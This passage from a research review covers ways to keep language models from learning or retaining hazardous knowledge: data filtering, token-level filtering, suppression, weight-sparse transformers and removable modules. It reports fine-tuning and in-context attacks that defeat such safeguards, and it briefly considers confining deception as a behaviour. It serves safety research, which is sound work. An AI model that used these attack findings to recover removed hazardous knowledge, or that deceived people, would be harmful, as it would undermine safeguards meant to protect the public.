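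The failure with cyan is probably the more general result. Giving a concept a direction doesn't stop other concepts from using it, even in a network with spare capacity, and the pressure to share directions is much greater in a language model. The success is harder to extend because a colour consists of three numbers, so a vector of four or five can represent it without the overlap that makes concepts hard to separate in a language model. A transformer's residual connections might also carry the concept past the layer where the developer reserved a place for it. The reported results come from the most selective of the best models among 60 training runs, and selectivity after deletion varied considerably between runs. The experiment shows that reserving a direction can work and what it takes to keep the direction exclusive, but not what drawbacks this would have in a large model.

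### Leaving the material out

A developer who never wants a model to have the knowledge can leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version also used a trained classifier in the last phase to keep some harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

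The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times more than models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text.

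O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer to the WMDP biology questions scores 46%, well above chance. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested their own models without showing them the options. A score somewhat above chance on the original questions may reflect skill at taking tests more than surviving knowledge.

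Filtering out whole documents is imprecise, since a page on farming may contain one sentence about a disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, trying to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. One version lets the model read the medical tokens but not learn to predict them, and another replaces them with a blank marker. With blanks, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) scored near chance on medical exams and did slightly worse on biology. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

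Although it lacked medical knowledge, the model trained with blanks learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was poor at distinguishing one medical field from another.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) combined filtering with suppression. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on filtered text and, at intervals, used gradient ascent to make medical text less likely. The model then needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone did. Suppression made new knowledge harder to acquire here, although it is fragile when it covers up knowledge that a model already has.

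### What a model can still infer or be told

Filtering out text about a subject doesn't necessarily remove a network's ability to deal with it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from stray phrases in documents that were otherwise in English. Cloud and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on images of only five of the ten handwritten digits could also encode the other five well, because all digits consist of similar strokes. When they routed each group of five to a different half of the encoding during training, one half held almost no information about the other half's digits.

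*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two unsolved problems: how far a language model can infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text, and whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. It also cites a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The favourable trends with size come from models with at most a few billion parameters, so they may not hold for the largest ones.

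A user can also supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the passage. The researchers point out that a model offers limited extra help if it only repeats what a person could have looked up. That is less reassuring for a model that can reason well about what it reads, because a filtered model lacks certain facts but keeps most of the machinery for using them.

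### Networks with few connections

All of these methods leave the rest of the network as densely connected as before. The argument for wide reorganisation assumes that many parts of the network use a given concept, and one can test how much this matters by training a network with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

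They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They froze every other part of the network at its average activation. At equal overall loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense one. Deleting only a circuit severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

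In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Someone who wanted to swap the roles of single and double quotation marks could feasibly inspect all 41 weights. But the other 32 connections may serve other purposes, so deleting the neurons and channels could affect more than quotation marks.

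Circuits for more complex tasks were less separate from the rest of the network. The main components of a circuit that counts nested brackets had 283 outside connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their description had another 1,217. Some concepts were still spread over several components that also did other jobs, although much less than in dense models.

Later work supports both the gain and its limits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights in dense models. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), researchers extracted circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts. For 11 of the prompts, deleting the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word at least fivefold. For some of the others, a small circuit could produce the word by itself, but the word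 kept much of its probability after the researchers deleted that circuit, so a network with few connections can still have more than one route to the same prediction.

Removing connections after training doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined image classifiers with up to 90% of their weights pruned. The circuits contained fewer weights because fewer were left, but they took up no smaller a share of the network. A network probably has to learn under the restriction to find a simpler way of computing the same thing.

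Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones. Making a sparse model wider improves the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The experiments partly support the premise, since fewer connections do make a circuit easier to isolate, but they also suggest that dense connections help make ordinary networks efficient.

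Gao and colleagues propose using sparse models as a guide to dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's activations for quotation-mark type and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. The method worked less well in a second example, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

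### Choosing what to confine

Apart from weight sparsity, every method here requires the developer to name the concept before or during training. These methods suit subjects that developers already worry about, such as virology, but not a false fact or a private address that somebody notices a year later, or a danger that nobody foresaw. Developers can, to some extent, reserve modules for many subjects, but they still have to choose those subjects in advance. When Roland and colleagues went from 4 to 20 subjects in a small model trained on children's stories, the removal became only slightly less complete.

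The labels need not be perfect, as absorption shows, but they determine what the module learns, and labels for dangerous biology are likely to catch harmless biology too. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier O'Brien and colleagues used was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering loses what the model could have learned from the harmless majority of flagged documents, while a removable module keeps that knowledge available to trusted users but not to anyone else.

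Some concepts may be hard to confine to one module, however good the labels are. Finding a security flaw takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to repair or exploit it, so removing a module that held all of this knowledge would also remove defensive skill. If the main network instead keeps enough knowledge to defend a system, it probably keeps much of what an attacker needs. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate such abilities cleanly.

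Dispositions are harder still, because they have no subject matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Cloud and colleagues did confine a behaviour in a toy setting, where an agent on a five-by-five grid could walk to a diamond or a ghost. They trained a separate module for each destination, although they could see which one the agent reached in only some episodes. Switching to the diamond module produced better behaviour than training on rewards alone, even when they could see the destination in only 1% of episodes. To do the same for deception, developers would need at least some reliable examples of a model deceiving someone, and the model would have to behave sensibly after they removed the deception module.
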